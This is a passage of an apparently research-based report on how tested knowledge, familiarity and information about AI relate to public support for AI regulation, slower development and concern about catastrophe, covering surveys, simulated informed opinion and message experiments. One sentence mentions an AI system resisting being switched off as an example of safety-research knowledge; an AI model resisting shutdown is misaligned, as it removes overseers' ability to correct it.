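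In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, more educated respondents supported regulation much more strongly, and the association with education was more than twice as large as the association with AI quiz scores. But better-off and better-educated people preferred less cautious regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, but its preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger.

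Since high and low scorers on the quiz had similar preferences for safety, the difference between elite and other respondents may reflect income or occupation more than knowledge of AI. Elite respondents may expect to gain more from innovation or be better protected if they lose their jobs. A voting scheme that used education to identify informed citizens could therefore give more weight to people who care less about safety, while a scheme that used an AI quiz might not.

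### Familiarity and the problem of overconfidence

*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) used surveys of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. Respondents rated their support for self-driving vehicles, autonomous surgery, autonomous cyber defence and autonomous weapons on a four-point scale. People with more familiarity and expertise were more supportive of all these uses except weapons.

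Horowitz and colleagues had predicted that autonomous weapons would be the exception. Americans know about these weapons from films and from campaigns against "killer robots", but hardly anyone has used one. People may also worry more about handing a decision to a machine when a mistake could kill civilians. Whatever the reason, familiarity with AI in general doesn't make people support every use of it.

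Experience with the particular task also mattered, sometimes in the opposite direction. People who used ride-sharing apps, and so already let someone else drive, were more positive about self-driving vehicles. But people were less favourable when AI would take over a task they usually did themselves.

These surveys predate ChatGPT. They also asked about support for using a technology, which is different from a view about regulating it. Someone can support autonomous surgery because she assumes the government will test the machines. The surveys' measure of familiarity combined knowledge with self-reported use, which Tully and colleagues found can be negatively related. In their Study 3, the people who had used AI tools most did worse on the knowledge test.

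That study also shows how self-descriptions can mislead. The 401 participants answered a questionnaire about their readiness to adopt new technology, which is a self-description, though not a self-rating of AI knowledge. Readiness correlated positively with test scores (0.27) and with past use of AI (0.17), but test scores correlated negatively with past use (about −0.28). A researcher who used readiness as a proxy for knowledge would conclude that informed people use AI more, although participants with higher test scores tended to have used it less.

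These findings are compatible because two measures with a correlation of 0.27 share only about 7% of their variation, so they can easily relate to a third variable in opposite ways. The same is true of tested and self-rated knowledge of AI, since studies have often found a weak link, or none, between them.

Overconfidence is one likely reason. A self-rating depends on both what people know and how readily they claim to know it. Someone who gets a good holiday plan from a chatbot may rate her knowledge of AI highly and support its wider use without being able to explain how the chatbot produced the plan. Someone who has taken a machine learning course may rate herself lower because she knows enough to see how much she doesn't understand.

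Gender could also distort self-ratings. In Study 3, men scored somewhat higher than women on the AI test. If men claim more knowledge than women with the same score, a group with high self-ratings will contain more men than their scores justify. In GovAI's survey, men supported developing AI more than women did, even after adjusting for programming experience and technical degrees. Self-rated knowledge would then appear to make people favour AI when the cause was something else about men. This problem should matter less for regulation, because *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no difference between men and women in support for it.

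Income could distort the relationship between self-rated knowledge and support for both AI and its regulation. People with high incomes were more supportive of AI in GovAI's survey and more supportive of regulating it in the seven-country survey. If they are also more likely to call themselves well informed, self-rated knowledge will appear to increase both kinds of support, even if they know no more than anyone else. In Study 3, income had almost no relation to test scores. A regression can correct for income and gender, but it can correct for people's confidence in their knowledge only if the same survey also tests that knowledge.

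### People who use AI every day

Pollsters ask about use more often than they test knowledge, and recent surveys suggest that heavy users also want regulation. Johns Hopkins University's *Even People Who Trust AI Want Rules for It* reports that more than 70% of Americans want a right to deal with a human instead of AI in medical, legal, educational and government settings. This rule and others had support from regular users and novices alike, and across party lines. The sample was 2,122 adults, according to Newswav's *Hate talking to AI customer support?*

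The university released the survey on 15 June 2026. Christopher Honey, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, said the support among daily users had surprised the researchers (Daily Caller News Foundation, *Americans really want more AI regulations*, 2026). This support is less surprising if frequent users have also seen AI make mistakes. A patient who likes asking a chatbot about her symptoms may still want a doctor to diagnose her.

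Daily chatbot users and other people could both favor a right to a human, but at different rates. About a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). If 60% of daily users and 77% of everyone else wanted this right, overall support would still be about 73%. The right is also a mild regulation, since it lets enthusiasts keep using AI as before. Support for it is therefore weak evidence that heavy users would accept rules that delayed new models.

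Heavy users also worry about AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that half of Americans were worried about AI in August 2026, and that the worry wasn't limited to people who avoid it. In the whole sample, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

Daily users may differ more from other people over who should regulate AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) describes a question about whether people would trust the judgement of an AI company's chief executive or their member of Congress more on AI regulation.

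| Answer | All adults | Daily users |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of an AI company | 26% | 44% |
| Member of Congress | 34% | 34% |
| Not sure | 40% | 22% |

Daily users trusted Congress no less than other adults did. A smaller share of them were unsure, and the share who trusted the chief executives was larger by the same amount. This may be because people who like a product think better of the company that makes it. The figure for daily users who weren't sure was calculated by subtraction.

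This result contrasts with the seven-country survey, in which people who did well on the quiz preferred government over technology firms more strongly. The questions differ, since trusting an executive's judgement isn't the same as wanting companies to write the rules. But if the contrast is real, a voting scheme that rewarded experience with AI could produce more self-regulation by companies, while one that rewarded quiz scores could produce less.

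Use is also a poor measure of knowledge because people who already like AI are more likely to use it. This bias should weaken as AI spreads and more people have to use it at work. Pew found that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, although it worded the question differently in 2024. If those figures are comparable, at least about a third of current users started during that time. As late and reluctant adopters join, users will become more like the rest of the public, and their average opinion of AI may fall even if no one changes their mind.

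### The questions nobody has put to both groups

Studies of the public have mostly compared better- and less-informed people on whether they like or use AI. Fewer have compared their views on regulation, and hardly any have compared their views on the pace of AI development or catastrophic risk.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) is the closest thing to a study of how these groups differ on the pace of AI development. It uses 1,099 Americans' answers to the Sentience Institute's 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey to examine what predicts support for slowing AI down and for banning some advanced systems. The analysis focuses on trust and perceived risk. It includes education and exposure to AI (both using it and seeing news about it) only as controls, and it has no test of knowledge. Because it holds perceived risk constant, it can't show the full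 difference between people with more and less exposure. It would miss any support for a slowdown that arises because exposure convinces people that AI is risky.

The table shows the direction of the results for each measure. A dash means that none of the studies discussed here reports a direct comparison.

| Measure | Support for using or developing AI | Stricter regulation | Slower development | Catastrophic risk |
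|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested knowledge | Lower for tasks that seem to need human traits, higher for others (Tully and colleagues) | Slightly higher (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*) | – | Less fear of AI's effect on humanity, but no policy question (Tully and colleagues) |
| Familiarity, including self-reported use | Higher, except for weapons (Horowitz and colleagues) | – | Control variable only (*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*) | – |
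| Programming experience | Higher (GovAI) | – | – | – |
| General education | Higher for AI, no difference for high-level machine intelligence (GovAI) | Higher (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*) | Control variable only (*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*) | – |
| Frequent use of AI | Higher, almost by definition | Regular users and novices both in favour (Johns Hopkins University) | – | – |

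The most important gap in the research is how tested knowledge relates to policy preferences on catastrophic risk, and the existing evidence doesn't support a confident guess. High scorers in Tully and colleagues' study were less afraid of AI, which suggests that they would give catastrophe a lower priority. But among the machine-learning researchers in Field's survey, those who knew the terms used in safety research were more worried than those who didn't. The answer may depend on what the test covers. People who can explain how a chatbot produces a sentence might give catastrophe a lower priority than people who can explain why an AI system might resist being switched off. A pollster could test this by adding a few questions of each kind to a national survey that already asks about extinction.

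## Estimating what a fully informed public would want

Simulated informed opinion, the method behind Brennan's simulated oracle, estimates what a public would want if everyone were well informed and otherwise unchanged. Researchers have used it to study elections, immigration, biotechnology and other subjects, but none of the simulations described here covers AI policy. A shift of the average size found on other policy questions would shrink, but not overturn, the American majority that says AI is developing too fast.

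Simulation estimates what the whole population would want if only people's knowledge changed. Polling only people who pass a knowledge test would be simpler, but the sample would be unrepresentative, because men, older people, graduates and people with high incomes tend to do better on tests of political knowledge.

The political scientist Larry Bartels applied this idea to American presidential elections in *Uninformed votes* (1996). Scott Althaus applied it to policy questions in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). *The case for modelled democracy* (2022), by the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, proposed using it to decide elections. Everyone would still take part, but a statistical model would use their answers to estimate what they would have said if informed, and those estimates would decide the result.

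### The method step by step

1. Score each person's knowledge. Respondents usually answer factual questions, and the analyst counts the correct answers or gives more credit for the more revealing ones. Bartels instead used interviewers' ratings of how well informed each respondent seemed.
2. Model the opinion. A regression estimates how support for a policy varies with knowledge, with traits such as age and education, and with interactions between the two. An interaction means that knowledge has a different effect on different kinds of people.
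3. Set everyone's knowledge to the top score, leave their other traits alone, and use the model to predict how likely each person would be to support the policy.
4. Average these predictions over the real population. The difference between this average and actual support is called the information effect.

For a yes-or-no opinion, the usual model is a logistic regression. With a single trait, the formula is:

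log(pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ)) = a + b × Kᵢ + c × Xᵢ + d × Kᵢ × Xᵢ

- pᵢ is the probability that person i supports the policy, so pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ) is the odds of support. "log" is the natural logarithm.
- Kᵢ is the person's knowledge, here 1 for high and 0 for low.
- Xᵢ is the trait, here 1 for a graduate and 0 for a non-graduate. Real models include many traits.
- a sets the level of support among non-graduates with low knowledge.
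- b is the effect of high knowledge among non-graduates.
- c is the difference between graduates and non-graduates when both have low knowledge.
- d is the interaction, meaning how much the effect of knowledge differs for graduates.

The last two steps then give:

informed support = Σ wᵢpᵢ* ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here pᵢ* is the model's prediction for person i with Kᵢ set to 1, wᵢ is a survey weight that makes the sample resemble the population, and Σ is the sum over everyone in the sample.

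Some analysts leave out the interactions. Bartels included them, but Ahlstrom-Vij lists none in his model of the Brexit referendum. A model without them assumes that knowledge pushes everyone in the same direction, so it could not show that learning about AI makes Democrats more supportive of a slowdown and Republicans less supportive.

### An invented example

Suppose 60% of the public are non-graduates, and 20% of them have high knowledge of AI. The other 40% are graduates, and 60% of them have high knowledge. All the figures in this example are invented.

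| Group | Share of the public | Support for slower AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Non-graduates, low knowledge | 48% | 70% |
| Non-graduates, high knowledge | 12% | 66% |
| Graduates, low knowledge | 16% | 62% |
| Graduates, high knowledge | 24% | 56% |

Support for slower development is 68.0% among people with low knowledge and 59.3% among people with high knowledge. Education accounts for nearly half of this raw 8.7-point gap, because graduates are less supportive at both knowledge levels and make up two-thirds of the high-knowledge group but only a quarter of the low-knowledge group.

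Fitting the formula to the table gives a = 0.847, b = −0.184, c = −0.358 and d = −0.064. For a graduate with high knowledge, the four coefficients add up to 0.241, which corresponds to a probability of 56%, as in the table.

If everyone had high knowledge, support would be 66% among non-graduates and 56% among graduates, the same as among those in each group who already have it. Informed support is therefore 0.60 × 66 + 0.40 × 56, or 62.0%. Actual support is 64.9%, so the information effect is a fall of 2.9 points, which still leaves a majority in favor.

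The fall is only a third of the raw gap, partly because more than a third of the public already has high knowledge and the simulation changes nothing for them. The rest move by the gap within their own education group, which is 4 points for non-graduates and 6 for graduates.

### What simulations have found on other subjects

In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels estimated how closely people's votes matched the ones they would have cast if fully informed. In the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, the average voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about 10 percentage points from the fully informed estimate. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. None of the elections would have had a different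 winner.

Althaus found larger effects on policy questions. Ahlstrom-Vij summarises the average effect as 12.8 points for individuals and 6.5 points for the public as a whole. A downward shift of 6.5 points would reduce the share of Americans who say AI is developing too fast from 64% to about 57.5%, which is still a majority. The 33% who see a high risk of extinction would still be a minority after an upward shift of the same size. However, some of the shifts Althaus found were much larger than average, and they quite often changed the majority or most popular view on an issue.

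In his results, simulated informed opinion was less conservative on environmental issues but more conservative on the proper limits of government activity. AI regulation resembles both, since it involves protecting the public from a technology and giving the state more power over companies. His results therefore don't show which way opinion on AI regulation would move.

Ahlstrom-Vij's referendum example used the British Election Study, a long-running academic survey. In the sample, 49.4% of those who said they had voted chose to remain in the European Union, and in the simulation this rose to 54.5%. The result depended somewhat on which traits he included. Leaving out party and union membership gave 55.7%, while adding a measure of authoritarian attitudes gave 51.9%.

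In *Modeling information effects in R with the informationeffects package*, Ahlstrom-Vij gives a second British example, based on 34,366 responses on immigration. Support for reducing immigration fell from a majority to a minority when the public was modeled as fully informed. The drop was close to 10 points in the version that adjusted only for demographic traits. The knowledge test had only four questions, and about 46% of the sample answered all of them correctly, so people can count as "fully informed" without knowing much.

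An experiment gives some reason to doubt such estimates. LSE's *A more informed electorate would benefit the Democratic Party* (2014) reports that giving people political information helped the Democrats, most of all among those who had known least. Bartels's simulation implied that more information would slightly hurt the party. The two results don't strictly conflict, because they cover different elections and different kinds of information, but they show that a simulation may not predict what happens when people learn something.

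### Traits that the survey missed

Simulation assumes that knowledge causes any remaining difference in policy preferences between better-informed and less-informed people who are otherwise similar. This is correct only if the model includes every confounder, and for AI an obvious one is interest in technology. People who enjoy technology learn more about AI and are probably more enthusiastic about it whatever they learn.

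The invented example shows how serious this could be. Suppose knowledge has no effect at all. Instead, 50% of technology enthusiasts and 75% of everyone else support slower development. If the enthusiasts are spread across the four groups as follows, support in each group comes out exactly as before:

| Group | Share who are enthusiasts | Resulting support |
|---|---|---|
| Non-graduates, low knowledge | 20% | 70% |
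| Non-graduates, high knowledge | 36% | 66% |
| Graduates, low knowledge | 52% | 62% |
| Graduates, high knowledge | 76% | 56% |

An analyst who had not measured enthusiasm would still report that support would fall to 62.0%, although teaching everyone about AI would leave it at 64.9%. A larger sample would not correct the error, because it comes from not measuring enthusiasm.

The philosopher David Estlund worries that some unknown bias might distort these models. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that no electoral system could meet a demand for certainty, and that if critics can name a missing trait, modelers should build a better model. Interest in technology is one such trait for AI, so by his standard a model of AI opinion should include it.

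Controlling for more traits can also cause errors. If learning about AI makes people interested in technology, and this interest changes their policy views, then holding interest constant would hide some of the effect of knowledge. In his software guide, Ahlstrom-Vij recommends leaving out party identification for a similar reason, although his referendum model included it. Measuring people's interest before they learn about AI, and their opinions afterwards, would reduce the problem.

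The same difficulty affects the best available data on AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found a 0.26-point gap in support for regulation between high scorers and others. If knowledge explained the whole gap, raising the other 77% to full marks would lift the average rating by 0.77 × 0.26, or 0.20 points, from 5.28 to 5.48 out of 7. But this estimate counts careless answers as ignorance, and it omits any effect knowledge has through perceived risk, which the regression held constant.

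### Facts that the test left out

A simulated public is informed only about whatever the test measures. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that the choice of questions matters little when testing political knowledge, because people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others. This may not hold for AI, since many of the machine-learning researchers in Field's survey knew little about safety research. A simulation based on a test of how chatbots work could give a different answer from one based on a test of safety research.

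Sturgis, Cooper and Fife-Schaw (2005), in *Attitudes to biotechnology*, estimated the opinions of a better-informed public using two measures of knowledge, one for science in general and one for modern genetics. An AI study could likewise simulate informed opinion separately for each kind of knowledge, to see whether the preferred policies differ.

Some relevant facts are unavailable to anyone. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who defined people's interests as "the preferences that people would have if their information were perfect". She included what they would know after living with the consequences of each choice. A voter who answers every question on an AI quiz correctly is still far from having perfect information, because neither the voter nor the experts, who disagree, know whether a slowdown would prevent a catastrophe.

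### When everyone learns at once

Some effects of knowing more about AI may depend on other people knowing less. An accountant who understands AI might be relaxed about rapid progress because she expects to adapt faster than her colleagues. If they knew as much as she does, she would lose that advantage and might prefer a slower pace. The simulation would instead predict that her colleagues become as relaxed as she is now.

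Politicians would also react to a more informed public. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that well-informed people often take cues from leaders who share their values, and that opinion becomes more partisan as people become more informed. If all Republicans followed AI policy closely, more of them might adopt President Trump's opposition to a slowdown, or he might change his position to suit them. A model fitted to data from before he took that position could not predict either change. Ahlstrom-Vij also notes that election simulations keep the same parties and candidates, although parties would probably offer an informed electorate something different.

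### What a study of AI policy would need

The survey behind *Governing Artificial Intelligence* included a knowledge quiz, a policy question and details of people's backgrounds, which are the basic elements needed to simulate what a fully informed public would want on regulation. It could not support a similar simulation for the pace of AI development or catastrophic risk. GovAI's 2019 survey covered support for developing AI, but it measured training in computing, which is a poor substitute for a knowledge quiz.

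The American National Election Studies and the British Election Study regularly include political knowledge questions, and their data are public. If the surveys also included questions on AI policy, researchers could estimate what the public would want if everyone passed a test like Brennan's. To estimate what people would want if they understood AI, researchers would also have to test respondents' knowledge of AI.

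A good study would ask separately about regulation, pace and catastrophic risk. It would test knowledge of how AI works, what the law already requires and what safety researchers worry about. It would also measure interest in technology and include attention checks to distinguish ignorance from carelessness.

The sample would have to be large. Ahlstrom-Vij cites a rule of thumb of at least 10 respondents for each quantity that a model estimates. His referendum model estimated 67 quantities, which calls for at least 670 respondents, and he had 1,467. But a sample that meets this minimum can still be too small to detect a slight shift. In the invented example, a simple random sample of 2,000 would estimate the 2.9-point fall with a margin of error of about 3.4 points, too imprecise to distinguish it from no change. Having an 80% chance of detecting the fall would require roughly 5,600 people.

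Estimates from models with many traits need more caution because, according to Ahlstrom-Vij, there is no established way to calculate their confidence intervals. Some groups can also contain too few informed people. If 23% of 2,000 respondents had full marks, dividing those 460 people by two genders, four age groups, three party groups and two levels of education would leave an average of fewer than 10 per group. The 460 might include only one or two older Republican women without degrees, so the estimate of what millions of such women would want if informed would depend heavily on the assumption that knowledge affects their views as it affects other people's.

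## Experiments that give people information about AI

Short texts about AI can change what people want from AI policy, usually by a few percentage points and in the direction of the text's argument. In the largest experiment on policy described here, an optimistic text lowered demand for government intervention and a pessimistic one raised it. Whether information makes people more cautious therefore depends on its content.

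### What random assignment settles and what it leaves open

Because researchers randomly choose who reads a text, neither confounders nor reverse causation can explain the results. The effect of the text is the average opinion of those who read it minus the average opinion of those who did not.

Reading a short text doesn't make anyone an expert, and the text can persuade without informing, for example by quoting a celebrity. Some respondents guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Even a real change of opinion may fade within weeks, whereas an engineer's knowledge mostly lasts.

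Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, which are hard to picture. Suppose attitudes to the pace of AI follow a bell curve, and everyone above a certain point on it says that AI is developing too fast. If 64% say so, as in the AP-NORC poll, that point lies 0.36 standard deviations below the average attitude. If a message raises everyone's attitude by 0.1 standard deviations, the point then lies 0.46 below the new average:

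new support = Φ(0.36 + 0.1) = 67.7%

Assuming attitudes follow a bell curve, support rises by 3.7 points. The same shift in attitudes would add about 4 points if support started at 50%, but only 1 point if it started at 95%, where few people are left to persuade. A message would need to lower attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations to reduce support from 64% to 50%.

Researchers need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. Field's experiment on AI experts had about 22 people per reading, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a shift only if the shift was larger than 0.8 standard deviations.

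### Messages about an arms race with China

The earliest of these experiments dates from June 2018 and was part of GovAI's survey of 2,000 Americans. Zhang and Dafoe told all respondents that the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. A control group read nothing more, while the others also read one of three short texts:

- The nationalist text argued that the United States should invest much more in AI to stay ahead, and quoted a leaked memo by a national security official.
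- The war-risk text warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not control. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition over AI the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity text gave the same warning word for word, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking. He said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but also that researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

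Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

| Text | Agree with more military investment | Agree with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 49% | 49% |
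| Nationalist | 48% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% |

Only the war-risk text had a statistically significant effect, and only on views about military investment. Zhang and Dafoe describe it as a 27% decrease in agreement, which is easy to misread as 27 percentage points. The share who agreed fell by 3 percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%. The average answer fell by about 0.2 on a scale from −2 to 2, or roughly 0.17 standard deviations.

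Even this result may be due to chance. The researchers compared three texts with the control group on two statements, and six independent comparisons would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. But with about 500 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed effects of 0.1 standard deviations, so the other texts may have had some influence too.

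The war-risk and common-humanity texts differed only in their quotations, yet only the war-risk text reduced support for military investment. If that difference is real, the war-risk quotation changed people's minds, rather than the warning both texts shared. Neither Musk nor Hawking was an AI researcher, so the experiment does not show how people respond to expert opinion. It also did not cover regulation or the overall pace of AI development.

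Some pollsters now include the argument about China in the question itself. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes a February survey of 1,741 registered voters, in which a majority consistently chose regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. The survey doesn't show how many people changed their answer because of the argument. To measure that, the pollsters would have had to leave the argument out for a randomly chosen half of the sample.

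The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) paired most policy options with the strongest objection to them and asked several questions in more than one framing. Support for oversight persisted across the framings. But the institute campaigns for caution, and opponents of regulation might have written stronger objections.

### Warnings about extinction

Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative.

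In the experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not make them less concerned about present harms. People were already much more worried about present harms than about catastrophic ones. The experiments averaged 3,600 participants each, so a large drop in concern about present harms would probably have shown up.

Hoes and Gilardi tested only individual readers. Governments and funders have limited money and staff, and could neglect present harms in favour of future ones, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* therefore goes too far when it concludes that the claim that long-term risks distract from present harms "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term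 risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

Concern is also different from a policy preference. A reader who becomes more worried about extinction might want stricter rules or slower AI development, or might decide that nothing can be done. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least. The researchers work in advocacy and communications and wanted to find messages that move people to act, which may not be the messages that inform them best.

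The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, has reported some of the largest changes. Its researchers asked people how concerned they were about AI, showed them an article or video, and asked again. Median concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after people saw an item from *The Economist*, according to *AI X-risk in the News*.

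Unlike the experiments above, this test had no control group. People who answer the same question twice, with an alarming article in between, can easily tell which change the researchers expect. Some will raise their answer to please the researchers or to show that they paid attention. A control group that read something unrelated would have measured part of this effect, and one that read an equally alarming article about a different danger would have measured more of it.

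The samples were also unusual. A reader commenting on *Paper Summary The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk*, which summarises Alexia Georgiadis's study of Americans and Dutch people for the organisation, warned that the survey platform Prolific attracts educated liberals. The reader said that 74% of its users had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Such people may react differently to an article in *The Economist* from people who distrust the press.

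The Existential Risk Observatory has a better measure of the general population's awareness of AI extinction risk. Since December 2022 it has asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and it counts as aware anyone whose list includes AI, robots or computers. The question doesn't mention AI, so it doesn't suggest the answer. But if people were asked immediately after reading an article about AI and extinction, it would mostly measure whether they remembered the article.

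### A warning signed by experts

In May 2023, prominent AI researchers and company leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A few days later, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults about the statement and estimated that 59% of the public agreed and 26% disagreed.

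Many of those who agreed probably thought extinction unlikely. In the same poll, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. People can still want the government to guard against disasters they think are unlikely. About 68% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

Because everyone in the poll read the statement, the results don't show whether it changed anyone's mind. Rethink Priorities had asked the same question about daily worry in April, before the statement came out. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50% would mean no change. That corresponds to a rise of about 0.07 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Many people may never have heard of the statement, so this comparison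 is weak evidence about how people respond to expert warnings. A cleaner test would show everyone the statement but tell only a random half who had signed it.

People rejected the CAIS statement for several reasons, and information about AI would address only some of them. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that the most common reason was that other problems mattered more. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8% thought that humans would stay in control. A briefing on safety research might persuade someone who assumes that AI will stay under control. It would probably be less likely to persuade someone who accepts that AI is dangerous but considers climate change more urgent.

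### Optimistic, pessimistic and balanced arguments

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, provide the best evidence on how different kinds of content affect support for government action. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A control group of 3,304 read no statement. The others read three paragraphs from an invented politician about AI and automation:

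- The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology.
- The pessimistic politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced politician called the future uncertain, described both possibilities, and promised to do both.

Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and why. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points. The standard deviations come from the same bell-curve calculation as before.

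| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | In standard deviations | Mention job losses as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −0.07 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +0.11 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.19 | +12.1 |

All of these changes are too large to be due to chance. The balanced statement increased demand for intervention by about twice the average of the other two effects. This could mean bad news has more influence than good news, but the gap could also be due to chance.

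The direction of the effect was less clear for specific policies. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for a group of measures that included stronger AI regulation and breaking up large technology companies, though the evidence for this was of borderline statistical significance. Respondents could select any number of policies, and reading any statement about AI may have prompted them to select more.

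Stronger opinions also did not lead to more action. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign a petition about AI. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced that share by about 3 percentage points, and the pessimistic statement made no clear difference.

It is hard to tell whether the statements informed people or merely persuaded them. If they worked by teaching facts, people who already knew about AI should have changed their minds less. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference by lack of knowledge about AI, which suggests persuasion. However, their questions covered industrial robots and how chatbots work, and someone could know about both without having thought about wages. (Only 24% knew that chatbots work by prediction. There were three answers to choose from, so random guessing would have produced 33%.)

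Other results fit the idea that people learned from the statements. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic. The other two statements increased concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. People reacted most to arguments they did not already believe, so their views moved closer together.

The effects do not seem to have lasted. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no differences between the groups. With roughly 750 people per group, comparisons between two groups had a margin of error of about 5 points. The follow-up survey would very likely have detected the original 9-point gap between the optimistic and pessimistic groups, but it could have missed a gap of 3 or 4 points. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government happened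 between the two surveys and may have overshadowed the few paragraphs about AI that participants had read.

### Facts about what AI can do

Battiston and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues that came closer to supplying plain facts than a politician's speech, which mixes predictions with promises. Workers watched videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos changed their support for restrictive policies such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. A demonstration is harder to dismiss than an argument, though the researchers still choose which task to show and whether to include the model's mistakes.

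Facts about how people manage AI can also affect people's views. Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine that they worked for a technology company and had come to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. One group learned that there were safeguards against the model's suffering, another learned that there were none, and a third learned nothing about safeguards. This information accounted for about 12% of the variation in support for the project, while whether a respondent was a researcher or a member of the public accounted for only about 1%. The facts in the scenario were simpler and more certain than most real facts about AI.

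*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), an experiment registered in June 2026, should provide more evidence on factual information. The plan was to randomly assign participants to one of three video conditions and, separately, to one of two conditions about capital. One of the main outcomes is an index of support for AI regulation.

### Which way information moves opinion

The next table groups the main treatments by content. For comparison, it also includes the poll about the expert statement and the test of the *Economist* item, neither of which was a randomised experiment.

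| Content | Treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Pessimistic politician (Battiston and colleagues) | More demand for intervention |
| Risk | Catastrophe headlines (Hoes and Gilardi) | More concern about catastrophe, no less about present harms |
| Risk | *Economist* item (*AI X-risk in the News*) | More concern, but no control group |
| Risk, with a famous person's warning | War-risk text (Zhang and Dafoe) | Less support for military AI |
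| Risk, with a famous person's mixed message | Common-humanity text (Zhang and Dafoe) | No clear change |
| Competition with China | Nationalist text (Zhang and Dafoe) | No clear change |
| Benefit | Optimistic politician (Battiston and colleagues) | Less demand for intervention |
| Balanced | Balanced politician (Battiston and colleagues) | More demand for intervention |
| Expert opinion | Extinction statement (Rethink Priorities) | Majority agreed, effect unknown |

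When a text clearly changed people's general attitudes, it moved them in the direction of its content. Giving people more information therefore has no single effect on support for regulation or concern about catastrophe. Someone who predicts that an informed public would want stricter rules has to specify what that public would have read.

If the optimistic statement moved opinion about the pace of AI as much as it moved demand for intervention, the share of Americans who say AI is developing too fast would fall from 64% to about 61%. Reducing it to 50% would take a shift five times as large. This suggests that a single article is unlikely to overturn the majority, although repeated exposure over several years might. These experiments did not test whether opinions about pace respond as opinions about intervention do.

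A balanced text seems the closest of these treatments to what a well-informed person would read, and it increased support for intervention. But deciding what is balanced requires a judgement about AI. Giving equal space to job gains and job losses is misleading if one is much more likely than the other, and experts disagree about whether it is. Organisers of deliberative polls face the same problem when they write their briefings, but their participants have hours to question experts about what the briefings left out.

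## Deliberative polls and citizens' panels on AI

People who spend time learning about AI and discussing it tend to become more favourable to it. In the largest such event described here, participants also became more opposed to chatbots using past conversations without telling the user. The experts in Pew's survey similarly combined optimism with worry about weak regulation. These events covered chatbots, AI agents and automated decisions about people, but not how fast AI should develop or how much priority catastrophic risk deserves.

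### How a deliberative poll works

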